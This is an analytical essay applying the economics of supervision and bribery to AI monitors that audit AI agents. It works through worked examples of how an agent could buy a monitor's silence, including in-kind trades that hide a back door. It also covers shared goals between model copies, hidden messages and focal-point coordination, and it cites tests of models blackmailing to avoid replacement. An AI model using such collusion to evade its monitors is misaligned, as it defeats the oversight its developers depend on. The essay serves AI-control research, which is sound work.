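# What substitutes for side-payments between an AI monitor and the AI agent it audits

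## What a bribe does in the economic theory of supervision

Many organisations pay one party to check on another. A company hires an auditor to go through a manager's accounts, a government sets up an agency to regulate a monopoly, and a factory owner puts a foreman over the workers. Economists call the party at the top the principal, the person or firm being checked the agent, and the one who checks the supervisor. The principal relies on the supervisor for information about the agent, but the agent may pay the supervisor to keep quiet. Since the mid-1980s economists, above all Jean Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont, have worked out how such payments affect an organisation and how the principal can respond.

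AI developers face a version of the same problem. An AI model can now work on its own for many hours, writing and running code, and it produces far more than a person can read. Developers therefore have a second model read the first one's work and flag anything that looks wrong. The first model has no obvious way to bribe the second, which owns nothing and has no career to advance. The second model could still have a reason to stay silent, and knowing exactly what a bribe does helps identify what that reason might be.

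### The parties, and what counts as collusion

The roles are the same as in the economic theory, except that the supervisor is called the monitor. The principal is the person or organisation that both the agent and the monitor ought to serve, usually a developer or its customer. The agent is the AI system that does the work, and the monitor is an AI model that checks the work and reports to the principal. A side-payment is a hidden transfer from the agent to the monitor in return for a false or missing report, and a side-contract is the hidden agreement to make that exchange.

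Discussing AI systems requires some further terms because one model can run many times at once. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which any sufficiently powerful computer can run. Each running process is an instance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls easy duplication a fundamental fact about AI systems, since it lets a developer spread the cost of training over millions of instances. An episode is one run of a model, from its instructions to its end. A copy is another instance with the same weights, possibly under different instructions. When a developer uses its best model both to write code and to review it, a copy is checking a copy, which has no parallel in human auditing.

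Even the boundaries of a single AI system are unclear. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that a developer can fork, modify or restart an AI agent at almost no cost. They imagine a developer that responds to a penalty on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", whose parameters differ by one percent. They are concerned with punishment, but bribery raises the same difficulty, because a bribe needs a recipient and an instance whose episode is over cannot collect it.

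Writers on collusion differ over whether it requires a payment. In *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, Baliga (1999) treats a supervisor and an agent as colluding when they can coordinate their messages to the principal and also make side-payments. Idowu and colleagues borrow a definition from the economics of cartels, in which several actors jointly depart from the rules to gain an advantage at others' expense. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as secretive cooperation at another party's expense, and they include AI systems whose interests complement each other in a way the principal would not want. This last usage suits AI monitors best because it does not presuppose that anyone gets paid, so collusion here means hidden cooperation between monitor and agent at the principal's expense. Hammond and colleagues note that many of the promising approaches to building safe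 AI, including those in which some AI systems help oversee others, rely on the systems not cooperating.

### How a principal outbids the agent

Supervision would be easy if the principal could see every transfer between the supervisor and the agent. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, illustrates this with a flat wage. A supervisor who earns the same whatever the report contains has no reason to lie, so the principal gets the truth by paying only the wage. Hidden transfers ruin this arrangement. The supervisor loses no wages by staying silent, so any favour from the agent is enough to induce silence.

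Tirole's 1986 version became the standard model of the problem, and he simplified it in 1992. Baliga restates the simplified form compactly. For example, suppose a contractor can make one unit of a good at a cost of either 200 or 300. Each cost is equally likely, and only the contractor knows which it is. The good is worth 500 to the principal, who wants it in either case and has to offer 300 because she doesn't know the cost. A low-cost contractor therefore makes a profit of 100.

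Now the principal hires a supervisor. When the cost is low, the supervisor finds proof of it six times in ten; when the cost is high, it finds nothing. It can show or hide the proof but cannot fabricate it. If it shows proof, the principal pays 200 instead of 300. The supervisor finds proof in three cases out of ten overall, so an honest, unpaid supervisor would lower the principal's expected payment from 300 to 270.

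The contractor learns what the supervisor has found, and the two can strike a side-contract before the supervisor reports. Disclosure would cost the contractor 100, so the contractor will pay up to 100 to prevent it. Some of the bribe is lost because it has to be paid indirectly. If four-fifths arrives, the supervisor can receive at most 80. The principal foresees this and promises the supervisor 80 for producing proof. The contractor cannot beat that offer, so the supervisor hands over the proof.

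Economists call such a contract collusion-proof because it leaves the supervisor and the agent no side-contract that would make both better off. When the supervisor finds proof, the principal pays 280, of which 200 goes to the contractor and 80 to the supervisor, and the expected total payment is 294. Honest supervision would have saved the principal 30, but the possibility of a bribe reduces that saving to 6, even though no bribe is ever paid. In general, the saving equals the chance of finding proof, times the agent's stake, times the fraction of a bribe's value that is lost in transfer. If bribes lost no value in transfer, the principal would do just as well without a supervisor.

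In Tirole's 1986 model, the cost of collusion comes instead from the supervisor's aversion to risk. The supervisor receives the full value of any bribe and signs its contract before it knows what it will find. The principal can then offer the full 100 for proof and cut the basic wage by 30, the expected value of the reward. A risk-neutral supervisor accepts, and the threat of collusion costs the principal nothing. A risk-averse supervisor wants extra pay for bearing the risk. At the extreme, a supervisor who judges a contract only by its worst outcome places no value on the reward, so the principal cannot cut the wage at all and the supervisor's information becomes useless. The 1992 version replaces risk aversion with a minimum on the supervisor's pay and a loss on bribes.

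*On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that the possibility of collusion adds no cost for the principal when the supervisor monitors the agent's effort and can conceal evidence but not fabricate it. The cost of 24 therefore applies to cases where the agent has a private cost advantage to protect, and does not carry over to every kind of oversight.

### The condition in one line

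Let *s* be what the agent stands to lose if the monitor reports, *k* the fraction of a transfer that reaches the monitor, and *w* what the monitor earns by reporting. Collusion pays when

*k* × *s* > *w*.

With *s* = 100 and *k* = 0.8, the principal has to set *w* at 80 or more to prevent a bribe. At exactly 80 the monitor is indifferent, and by convention the theory assumes it then tells the truth. If *w* were 60, any side-payment between 75 and 100 would suit both sides. The monitor would receive 60 out of a payment of 75, which just makes up for the lost reward, and the agent would rather face the report than pay more than 100. If *w* were 90, the agent would have to pay at least 112.50 to protect 100, so there would be no deal.

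The quantity *w* is the reward for a report with evidence in it minus the reward for an empty one, so a monitor that scores equally well either way has a *w* of zero, however high its score. If the principal sometimes discovers what the monitor kept back, the cost of silence, *c*, is *w* plus the chance of discovery times the penalty, and *c* replaces *w* in the condition. For example, a *w* of 60, a one-in-ten chance of discovery and a penalty of 200 give *c* = 80, which has the same effect as a *w* of 80 with no checks.

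*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) derives the same condition for a regulatory agency that reports to the US Congress on a monopoly. Giving the agency one dollar's worth of benefit costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, so a λ of 0.25 corresponds to a *k* of 0.8. The condition is that the firm's cost of making up the agency's lost income must exceed the firm's stake. The paper attributes the lost value of transfers to the legal risk that cash creates for both parties and to the drawbacks of favours in kind, such as entertainment. These favours are worth less to an official than the money they cost, and an official with some sense of public service may dislike taking them.

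Cash bribes are rare in the cases these economists had in mind. Laffont and Tirole think the hope of a later job with the regulated firm is more common, and they mention firms that refrain from criticising an agency in public or that help politicians with influence over it. In Tirole's more everyday examples, workers keep the shop quiet in return for a foreman covering for them, and doctoral students in some countries do research for the adviser who will recommend them. This matters for AI because the theory does not require money. Anything of value to the monitor can serve as *k* × *s* if the agent can provide it and the principal cannot forbid or see it.

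The principal can deter bribes by shrinking the stake *s* as well as by raising the supervisor's reward *w*, and Laffont and Tirole regard shrinking the stake as an organisation's typical response. In their model, an efficient firm profits by passing for an inefficient one. Congress therefore offers firms that appear inefficient less reward for cutting costs, so an efficient firm gains less from the pretence and has less to spend on bribes to protect it. This creates real waste, because firms that truly are inefficient also make less effort and produce less. Cutting the stake from 100 to 50 halves the reward the supervisor needs, from 80 to 40.

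Because the principal sets terms that prevent bribery, the theory predicts few visible bribes even where the threat is severe. Laffont and Tirole compare detected collusion to the tip of an iceberg, with the larger part being the rules and weak-incentive contracts that prevent it. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor is incorruptible, since it may equally mean that the principal has set *w* high enough to deter bribes.

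The agent may also bribe the monitor before it searches. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to this case, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. On the figures above, a low-cost contractor faces a six-in-ten chance of losing 100, so it would pay up to 60, of which 48 could reach the supervisor. By not looking, the supervisor gives up a six-in-ten chance of 80, also worth 48, but avoids the cost of searching. If that cost is 3, the supervisor gains by taking the bribe, and the principal has to raise the reward to 85 to deter it. Bac and Kucuksenel likewise find that the principal deters such bargains by widening the gap between the two wages, and can ignore them where searching is cheap and likely to succeed. For an AI monitor, the equivalent would be skimming a long transcript, which leaves no suppressed finding for anyone to discover.

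### Evidence to hide and reports to invent

Everything so far depends on the assumption that the supervisor can conceal evidence but not fabricate it. Economists call such evidence hard. A log entry showing that the agent deleted a failing test is hard evidence, because the principal can look at the entry. But much of what AI monitors produce is soft information, such as a rating of seven out of ten for suspicious behaviour, for which the principal has only the monitor's word.

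When information is soft, meaning the supervisor needs no proof, a reward for reporting also encourages guessing. A supervisor that earns 80 for announcing a low cost will announce one every time it finds nothing. If the cost is actually high, the contractor refuses to work for 200 and the false report earns nothing. But in the two cases out of ten where the cost is low and the search has failed, the supervisor collects 80 for a guess. A principal who raises *w* to outbid the agent therefore also pays for guesses.

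Baliga shows that a principal can get round this by asking the contractor for a separate report. If the two reports disagree, neither party is paid. If both report a low cost, the contractor receives 200 and the supervisor 80. If both report finding nothing, the contractor receives 300 for the good and the supervisor nothing. The supervisor can no longer gain by inventing a finding on its own, because the contractor's report will contradict it. The two could agree to conceal a real finding, which would raise the contractor's payment by 100, but the contractor would need to spend all of that to replace the supervisor's 80. The principal's expected bill is 294, the same as with hard evidence.

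This repair needs some friction between the colluders. In Baliga's mechanism, the friction is the loss on transfers. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) finds another source in what the colluders do not know about each other. The supervisor has only a rough idea of the agent's costs, so the two have to bargain, and they sometimes fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both. The principal gains from these failures. If the supervisor knows the agent's costs exactly, the two act as one party and soft supervision is worth nothing. The most useful supervisor is therefore informed but not perfectly informed, so choosing the monitor that understands the agent best may be a mistake.

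Tirole's 1985 paper describes a case in which the principal cannot fix the problem of collusion. A production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and can forge the count, while the principal observes only that the pieces arrived. If the engineer and the worker can make hidden transfers, they will always report whatever count brings in the most money and split the surplus, so the principal would do better not to hire the engineer. In a third case, between this one and the hard-evidence model, the supervisor can falsify evidence but only with the agent's help. This case may be the closest to AI oversight, where the agent often writes the logs that the monitor reads.

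### Who holds the parties to the bargain

In most of these models a side-contract binds like any legal contract. The supervisor suppresses the proof, the agent pays, and neither can back out. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption that gives an upper bound on what collusion can achieve. Real side-contracts are illegal and rely on trust, reciprocity or the prospect of future dealings.

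Without the imaginary court to enforce the bargain, one party has to act first. Suppose *w* is 60 and the agent pays 90 in advance, of which the monitor receives 72. The monitor can keep the 72, file the report anyway and collect the 60 as well. If the monitor instead stays silent first, the agent has no further reason to pay. Economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a party has no reason to keep its promise once it has what it wanted. Some bargains do enforce themselves, chiefly between parties who meet repeatedly, and Tirole thinks this is why large organisations rotate their supervisors and bring in outside consultants.

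The upper bound is reassuring to a principal because a contract that defeats perfectly enforceable bribes will also defeat less enforceable ones. But it only bounds what transfers can do. A monitor that values the agent's success for its own sake needs no transfer, and a *w* of 80, which was just enough to outbid the agent, may not be enough to outweigh that preference.

### The jobs a payment does

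Set out this way, a side-payment does three jobs at once, which are easy to confuse because a bundle of banknotes does them all.

A bribe compensates the monitor for staying silent. Silence costs the monitor *w*, or *c* where there are penalties, and the payment must cover that amount after losses. Money works well for this because it is divisible. In the example where *w* is 60, the parties can settle on 80, 93 or any other figure in the range, so the agent need not overpay. A favour of fixed size may be too small to cover the monitor's cost, or worth more than the agent has at stake.

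A payment also lets the two parties settle when and how they are held to the bargain. They can agree on half before the report is due and half after, or leave the sum with a go-between, and once the money has moved neither side owes anything. By contrast, an official who goes easy on a defence contractor in the hope of a job after retirement does his part years before the contractor does, with nothing in writing. The job may still be worth more to him than any bribe the contractor would dare to pay in cash. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, on officers who risk losing a second career in industry if they control contractors too strictly.

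Finally, the payment shows that both have agreed. An agent that offers money reveals that it has something to hide, and a monitor that takes the money reveals that it will help, so each knows what the other will do. This knowledge is essential under Baliga's arrangement of separate reports, because a supervisor who keeps quiet while the contractor confesses gives up the reward and gets nothing in return. Parties who do not pay each other need another way to reach the same understanding. They might exchange messages, including hidden ones. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, by now an old model, got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time. They also note that two systems can coordinate without any messages if a common cause shapes both.

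A payment shows the colluders that they have an agreement, but it can show investigators the same thing. Tirole says this is why most hidden transfers are not money. A principal who finds that a student has paid an adviser in cash needs no further evidence of a deal, while a contractor who hires a retired official can always say that the official was the best candidate. The evidence may be even weaker with AI systems. Idowu and colleagues argue that it can be nearly impossible to prove whether an AI agent meant to coordinate with another or fell into a profitable pattern by accident. If a monitor misses something and the principal finds no payment, the principal cannot easily tell whether the monitor colluded or made a mistake.

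## What an AI monitor could gain or lose by staying silent

Nobody can bribe an AI monitor that only reads a transcript, writes a verdict and stops, because it has no money and nowhere to keep any. But some AI agents can now hold money.

### Agents with wallets

The best AI models can clearly handle a payment. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a December 2025 experiment, agents running on the company's Claude models traded employees' belongings on their behalf. Each agent had $100 to spend, and together they struck 186 deals. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The models paid in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, through x402, a protocol for paying per web request. The budgets in the published examples came to a few cents. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini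 4 Argon each completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. Other models were easier to cheat. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases.

Commercial products keep an agent's spending under human control. Visa and OpenAI plan to let users set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, asks a person to approve every purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) expects this safeguard to disappear. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has announced separate wallets for agents, with limits that the human account holder sets. Papper argues in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that owners can relax about an agent that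 is responsible for $10 rather than $1,000.

Under US law, an AI wallet cannot own property or bear liability, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, so the money is never legally the agent's own. But a bribe doesn't require legal ownership. The monitor only has to control the money and have a use for what it buys. A monitor that could rent extra computing time might have a use for a few dollars, but it would have none if it shut down after its verdict.

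A principal who provides the monitor's and the agent's wallets can read both balances, but payments between outside wallets are harder to trace. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on one blockchain over 280 days, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each on average. About 85 percent of them were circular or stayed within a group of linked wallets. The records are public but don't show who controls a payment, so a bribe of a few cents could pass for a purchase of data.

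### Payment in kind

An agent is more likely to have something else a monitor can use than to have money. Suppose a monitor earns one point for each real fault it finds in a piece of code. The agent wrote the code and may know where the faults are, so it could point out four trivial ones in return for the monitor's silence about a deliberate back door. The monitor gets its four points before the episode ends, and the principal thinks the agent was candid and the review productive.

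The agent could also reward the monitor's silence by doing some of its work, such as writing the tests the monitor was supposed to write or drafting its report. Models readily do such work without getting anything in return. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents with separate rewards bypassed an unavailable reviewer to help one another in 58.8 percent of runs on one benchmark. If the agent and the monitor share a computing budget, the agent can also finish early and leave more of the budget for the monitor. If two models take turns marking each other's work, one can give a generous grade in return for another.

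Most of these trades depend on how the principal has arranged the work. An agent cannot offer grades if it has no say in the monitor's score, or computing time if the two share no budget. It can still offer answers, because it writes much of the transcript that the monitor has to read.

### Reward and the cost of silence

A human supervisor who hides a finding gives up a bonus. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is reward, the score that a training process assigns to the model's output and uses to adjust its weights. The model doesn't receive or accumulate this score the way an employee does pay, and after training there is often no score at all. The simplest case to start with is a monitor that is still in training and cares about its score.

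Suppose this monitor is 80 percent sure that the agent has cheated. A correct report would earn it 3 points more than an empty one, and a false alarm would earn it 2 points less. Reporting is therefore worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 points, which the monitor forgoes if it stays silent. Silence also carries a risk. If the principal rechecks the work and finds that the monitor ignored real cheating, the monitor loses 30 points, and it puts the chance of this at one in ten. Adding the two gives the cost of silence, *c*:

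*c* = 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.

An inducement must be worth more than 5 points to this monitor to sway it. If it consists of trivial faults worth one point each, it would take six.

More than half of *c* here comes from the monitor's own estimate of the risk of discovery. If it puts the chance at one in fifty, *c* falls to 2.6, however often the principal actually rechecks. Ambiguous evidence also lowers *c*. If the agent hides its cheating well enough that the monitor is only 40 percent sure of it, reporting is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0 points. The chance of being caught ignoring real cheating also halves, to 0.05, so *c* is 1.5. The agent may do better by obscuring the evidence than by paying the monitor to stay silent.

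### What the monitor cares about

The figure of 5 holds only if the monitor takes both the lost points and the later penalty into account, which depends on how it was trained.

If a monitor acts only to raise its reward in the current episode, the penalty affects its choice only if the recheck happens before its score is final. If the recheck comes a week later, *c* is 2. A small inducement can sway such a monitor, but only if it raises the monitor's score before the episode ends, as the list of trivial faults does. Neither a promise about next month nor the agent's success would affect its choice.

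A monitor might have goals that reach beyond the episode, such as seeing a certain line of research go ahead or keeping its own weights in use. It would care about points only as far as they affect those goals, so it would measure a loss by the damage to them. A recheck next week would still matter to it. The penalty could be severe, because developers might retrain the monitor to want something else, and the retrained model would no longer work towards the old goal. But this monitor could also have more reasons to stay silent. It could do so in return for a promise, if it had reason to believe the agent would keep it, or because it wants what the agent is trying to bring about.

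Training may instead produce a monitor that follows habits without weighing what it could gain or lose. It flags whatever resembles the misconduct in its training examples and passes the rest, so offering it a share of the proceeds, however large, would not give it a reason to stay silent. An agent might still keep it from reporting by describing a harmful step as routine maintenance, or by wording a request for silence so that it triggers a habit of being helpful.

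Some experiments suggest that language models can ignore payoffs even when they can see them. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 scenarios about environmental policy. In 12 of the scenarios, the payoffs favoured an outcome in which industry pollutes and nobody resists. Models that received a description of their role's motives almost never reached that outcome, even with the full table of payoffs. With the table but no description, the two Qwen models reached it in 65 to 90 percent of cases, while the Llama and Mistral models still did not. The models were small and far behind current ones, and a role described in a prompt is different from a habit acquired in training. The payoffs were also only numbers, which the models had no evident reason to want.

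### Two copies, two kinds of goal

When the monitor is a copy of the agent, the two have the same weights, but whether they want the same thing depends on what their goals are about.

Suppose two copies both want a certain river to stay undammed. One is writing a planning report and slants the figures against the dam, and the other is checking the report. If the monitor's silence would ensure that the river stays undammed, and that outcome is worth 8 points to each copy on the scale used for *c*, then the monitor gains 8 and loses 5 by staying silent. The agent doesn't have to pay the monitor or even know that it is there. Keeping the river undammed is an impersonal goal, meaning a goal about how the world is, so any holder can advance it for every other holder.

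Now suppose two copies each want a high score for themselves. The agent has cheated on its task and will gain 8 points if nobody reports it. If the monitor stays silent, it gains nothing and loses 5 points. Each copy has a self-regarding goal, meaning a goal about what happens to a particular instance. Both could describe that goal as "a high score for me", but "me" refers to a different instance in each case. The monitor is therefore no easier to bribe than an unrelated model would be. The agent would have to find a way to give it more than 5 points' worth of the 8-point gain.

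It isn't always obvious whether a model's goal is self-regarding. A monitor's wish to survive is self-regarding if it wants its own process to keep running. But if it wants its weights to be preserved, each copy can help fulfill that wish for the others. Self-regarding goals can also coincide when the principal scores the agent and the monitor jointly, because whatever raises one score then raises the other.

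### Whether the economic theory applies

Talking about wages and bribes means treating an AI model rather like an employee. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) defend this comparison in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They argue that principal-agent theory requires only that one party knows things the other cannot easily check and that their goals conflict. Each model in a larger system sees its own part of the task, can take in only limited text, and does much of its computation where nobody can read it. A principal who checked everything would lose the benefit of delegating. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite simulated tests in which some models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their aims.

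Economists have two main tools for preventing collusion: they restrict what the parties can do, and they attach payments and penalties to the results. Restrictions carry over easily to AI, since a developer can deny a model access to a tool, but payments are more doubtful. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies them directly to an AI supervisor, which earns a salary plus a bonus tied to its team's measured output. Monitoring makes the measurement more accurate without raising the supervisor's expected pay, so in Ray's equations the supervisor monitors only if it dislikes risk and wants a steadier bonus. Ray suggests that an AI system might dislike risk because a very low payoff could exhaust its budget and force it to power down. That reason would apply to a system that paid its own running costs, but not to a monitor without a budget. Ray's supervisor cannot falsify the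 measurement, but one that could would earn a larger bonus by inflating the team's results, so the principal's own payment would in effect act as a bribe.

Rewarding a monitor in training differs from paying an employee, who already wants money, because training shapes what the monitor wants. The same reward for correct reports may produce a monitor that wants to catch cheating, one that wants high scores, or one that habitually flags certain patterns. Only the monitor that wants high scores would want the reward the way an employee wants pay.

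Rauba and colleagues consider the related objection that even people often fail to maximise their own utility, so there is little reason to expect language models to do so. They reply that utility maximisation is a more natural assumption for AI systems than for people, because developers train and deploy these models to optimise objective functions. This conflates what training optimises with what the resulting model pursues. Their own argument relies on that distinction, since they hold that goal conflicts can arise from training and that custom reward signals have not stopped models from acquiring goals of self-preservation.

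Weighing what a monitor gains by staying silent against what it loses does not depend on money, so this comparison can still describe any monitor that weighs outcomes, whatever it values. The more specific results of the economic models are less safe to apply to AI monitors, because they change with the details of the set-up, as they do between Tirole's model and Kessler's.

Rauba and colleagues also concede that it is unclear what a contract means when one party is a language model. They suggest treating the model as entering a contract when the developer's security team releases it to the public. But the model cannot refuse the job, which favours the principal. A developer does not have to compensate the monitor for the uncertainty of its reward, and can double the reward for a correct report during training without spending more. A larger reward still encourages guessing, though.

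## Whether shared goals suffice without any exchange

A monitor that wants the agent to succeed may stay silent even if the agent offers it nothing. The case of the two copies that wanted an undammed river makes such cooperation look easier than it usually is, because the monitor's silence alone was enough to save the river. Suppressing one report normally makes a larger outcome only slightly more likely, while the monitor still faces the full consequences of suppressing it.

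### The condition for unpaid silence

Let *V* be what success is worth to the agent, in the same points as the cost of silence *c*, and let *d* be the amount by which the monitor's silence raises the chance of success. The goal overlap, *a*, measures how much the monitor values the agent's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the agent does). By staying silent, the monitor expects to gain *d* × *a* × *V* and to lose *c*, so it stays silent when

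*d* × *a* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose success is worth 1,000 points to the agent, the monitor's silence raises the chance of success by one percentage point, and *c* is 5, as in the earlier example. A monitor with complete overlap gains 0.01 × 1 × 1,000 = 10 points by staying silent and loses 5, so it stays silent. A monitor with an overlap of 0.3 would gain only 3 points, so it reports. The break-even overlap is 0.5.

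The difference that silence makes can be tiny even when the agent's plan is likely to succeed. Suppose a second monitor reads the same work and reports cheating four times in five. The first monitor's silence then helps only in the fifth of cases where the second doesn't report, so *d* falls from 0.01 to 0.002. A monitor whose goals fully overlap with the agent's would gain 2 points from staying silent and lose 5. If it expects the second monitor to share the goal and stay silent too, *d* returns to 0.01.

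A very large *V* can make up for a small *d*. If success is worth a million points to the agent, one extra chance in 100,000 is worth 10, and a *c* of 5 no longer deters a monitor with complete overlap. But *c* may grow along with *V* if the monitor cares only about the shared goal. Suppose silence raises the chance of success by one percentage point, but the principal has a one-in-ten chance of discovering it and would then retrain the monitor, which would lower the chance of success by five percentage points. The expected loss is half a percentage point, which is less than the gain, so the monitor stays silent. *V* and *a* multiply the gain and the loss equally, so they don't affect the choice.

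Idowu and colleagues in effect assume that *a* is zero. They propose dedicated overseer agents that, unlike the agents they watch, have no stake in the primary reward. But a monitor may still have a stake in what the agent brings about, and scoring the two separately does not remove it.

If the monitor values the outcome more than what it gives up by staying silent, it needs neither compensation nor anyone to hold it to a bargain. A bribed monitor could keep the money and report the agent anyway, but a monitor that gains by staying silent has no reason to report. The agent will finish what it started because it wants the outcome too. However, neither can tell from the shared goal alone what the other will do.

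Partial overlap reduces the bribe needed, even when it isn't enough by itself. The monitor with an overlap of 0.3 is only 2 points short, so a favour worth slightly more than 2 would sway it, while a neutral monitor would need more than 5. Shared goals can also replace part of a payment in ordinary employment. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) model workers who care about their organisation's mission, such as doctors and teachers. A worker's effort equals the bonus for success plus the value the worker places on success, so a worker who values success more needs a smaller bonus to make the same effort. If success is worth 0.6 to the employer and nothing to the worker, the best bonus for the employer is 0.3 and the worker's effort is 0.3. If the worker values success at 0.2, the best bonus falls to 0.2 and effort rises to 0.4. A worker who values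 success at least as much as the employer may need no bonus.

### Supervisors who care about the people they supervise

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams, which covers organisations whose members all want the same thing. Radner (2018) describes a team as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs, who control different decisions and may have different information. Groves (1973) points out in *Incentives in Teams* that such a group has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest. They still have to work out who should observe what, whom to tell, and how to act on partial knowledge. An agent and a monitor whose goals overlap completely are a team in this sense, but the team does not include the principal.

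Groves wanted to help the head of an organisation turn employees into a team. One familiar way is to give them a share of the profits, and in his model any positive share is enough because employees lose nothing by making the right decision. Goal overlap is like giving the monitor a profit share in the agent's success. But the monitor does lose something by staying silent, so a small share isn't enough.

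*Optimal Contracts for Lenient Supervisors* (Giebe and Gürtler, 2008) comes closest to modelling goal overlap directly. In its model, the supervisor's utility is its wage plus λ times the agent's utility, where 0 ≤ λ < 1. The agent receives a bonus if the supervisor reports good work. Because the report alone determines the bonus, *d* equals 1. A supervisor who cares about the agent needs extra pay of λ times the bonus to give a bad report. If the bonus is 10 and λ is 0.3, the extra pay is 3.

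The principal has to know λ to set this figure correctly. If she offers 3 extra for a bad report and the supervisor does not care about the agent, it will report bad work whatever the agent did. If she pays a flat wage, an indifferent supervisor has no reason to lie, but one that cares about the agent even slightly will always report good work.

Giebe and Gürtler find that the flat wage can nevertheless be the best contract. Suppose effort costs the agent 10, and half of all supervisors are indifferent to the agent while the other half are lenient. The principal sets the bonus at 20 and charges the agent 10 in advance. An agent who does no work gets the bonus only from a lenient supervisor, so the expected bonus is 10. Working raises it to 20, which just covers the cost of the effort, so the principal gets the work she wants despite some undeserved praise.

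That solution depends on the agent not knowing which supervisor it will face. An AI agent whose monitor is a copy of itself may have a good idea of how lenient the monitor is, and the developer may have deployed the same pairing thousands of times. A developer would also find it hard to charge an AI agent in advance. Giebe and Gürtler find that without that charge, the principal cannot achieve the ideal result, though tolerating leniency may still be the best she can do.

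Caring about the agent may also affect how hard a supervisor looks. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) studies officials who care to varying degrees about their clients. A 2004 draft contrasts surgical patients with tax cheats. Patients want surgery only if they need it, so a doctor who cares about them diagnoses more carefully. Tax cheats benefit from an inspector who knows little, so an inspector who sympathises with them investigates less carefully. The principal therefore does better with inspectors who are biased against taxpayers.

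Complaints strengthen the case for hostile officials. In the draft's example, a customer who receives too little change can point out the mistake, but has no reason to mention receiving too much. An AI agent would likewise dispute a false alarm and keep quiet about a false clearance, so the principal would hear mostly about monitors that were too strict. This suggests choosing a monitor with a negative *a*, one that wants the agent to fail. But Prendergast assumes that officials report whatever they find, whereas a hostile monitor that can report suspicions without proof could also make them up.

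### What each side has to expect of the other

An agent that has bought its monitor's silence knows roughly what it has bought. An agent that relies on shared goals has to guess. Suppose it gains 100 points by cheating if the monitor stays silent and loses 300 if the monitor reports. If it puts the chance of silence at *p*, cheating is worthwhile when

100 × *p* > 300 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 0.75. At 70 percent, the agent expects to lose 20 points by cheating, and at 80 percent it expects to gain 20. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so harsher penalties for the agent make it demand more certainty about the monitor.

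The monitor also has to guess whether a suspicious action in the agent's transcript is a step towards their shared goal, a blunder, or a test the principal planted. In the example with complete overlap, silence is worth 10 points if the agent is pursuing the goal and nothing otherwise. With a *c* of 5, the monitor needs to be more than 50 percent sure of the agent's purpose before staying silent. An agent and a monitor that want exactly the same thing can therefore still fail to cooperate. The agent may be only 70 percent sure of the monitor and do nothing, or the monitor may be only 40 percent sure of the agent and report it.

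The monitor and the agent could coordinate by exchanging hidden messages. If both run on the same model, the developer may also have given them a channel by accident. A language model turns the text it reads into internal numbers called activations. The online post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a developer who has a model write some code and then adds a request to criticise the code for security flaws. While writing the criticism, the model can still use its activations from the original prompt, including any signal that this is the moment to cheat. Putting a new instruction at the very start of the text removes this channel, because the model then has to process everything again.

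Without messages, the monitor and the agent need what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a choice that stands out to everyone who has to make it. Two strangers who have to meet in a city without arranging a place may both go to the main station at noon. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random picks would match one time in a hundred, but people match much more often because they tend to choose numbers such as 1, 50 or 100.

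Shared training may supply focal points because models with the same weights find the same answers obvious. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* by asking people and 16 language models to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. When they rewarded matching answers, two copies of a model agreed 72 percent of the time on average, and two people 31 percent. When they rewarded different answers, copies still agreed 27 percent of the time, and people 4 percent. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies but more often than people. Some of the agreement between copies therefore comes from similarity alone, since it persisted when they were rewarded for differing. But agreement also rose when matching was rewarded, and in their written reasoning the models considered what the other player would find obvious.

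These figures don't translate directly into the chance that a monitor stays silent. Both players in the experiment saw the same question, whereas an agent and its monitor have different instructions and read different text. Ballestero and colleagues found that giving the models different personas reduced agreement, while telling them they were playing against an identical copy made little difference. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated better, but that more reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often produced an elaborate argument and then picked the first option on the list. Two models that do this will choose differently if their lists start with different options.

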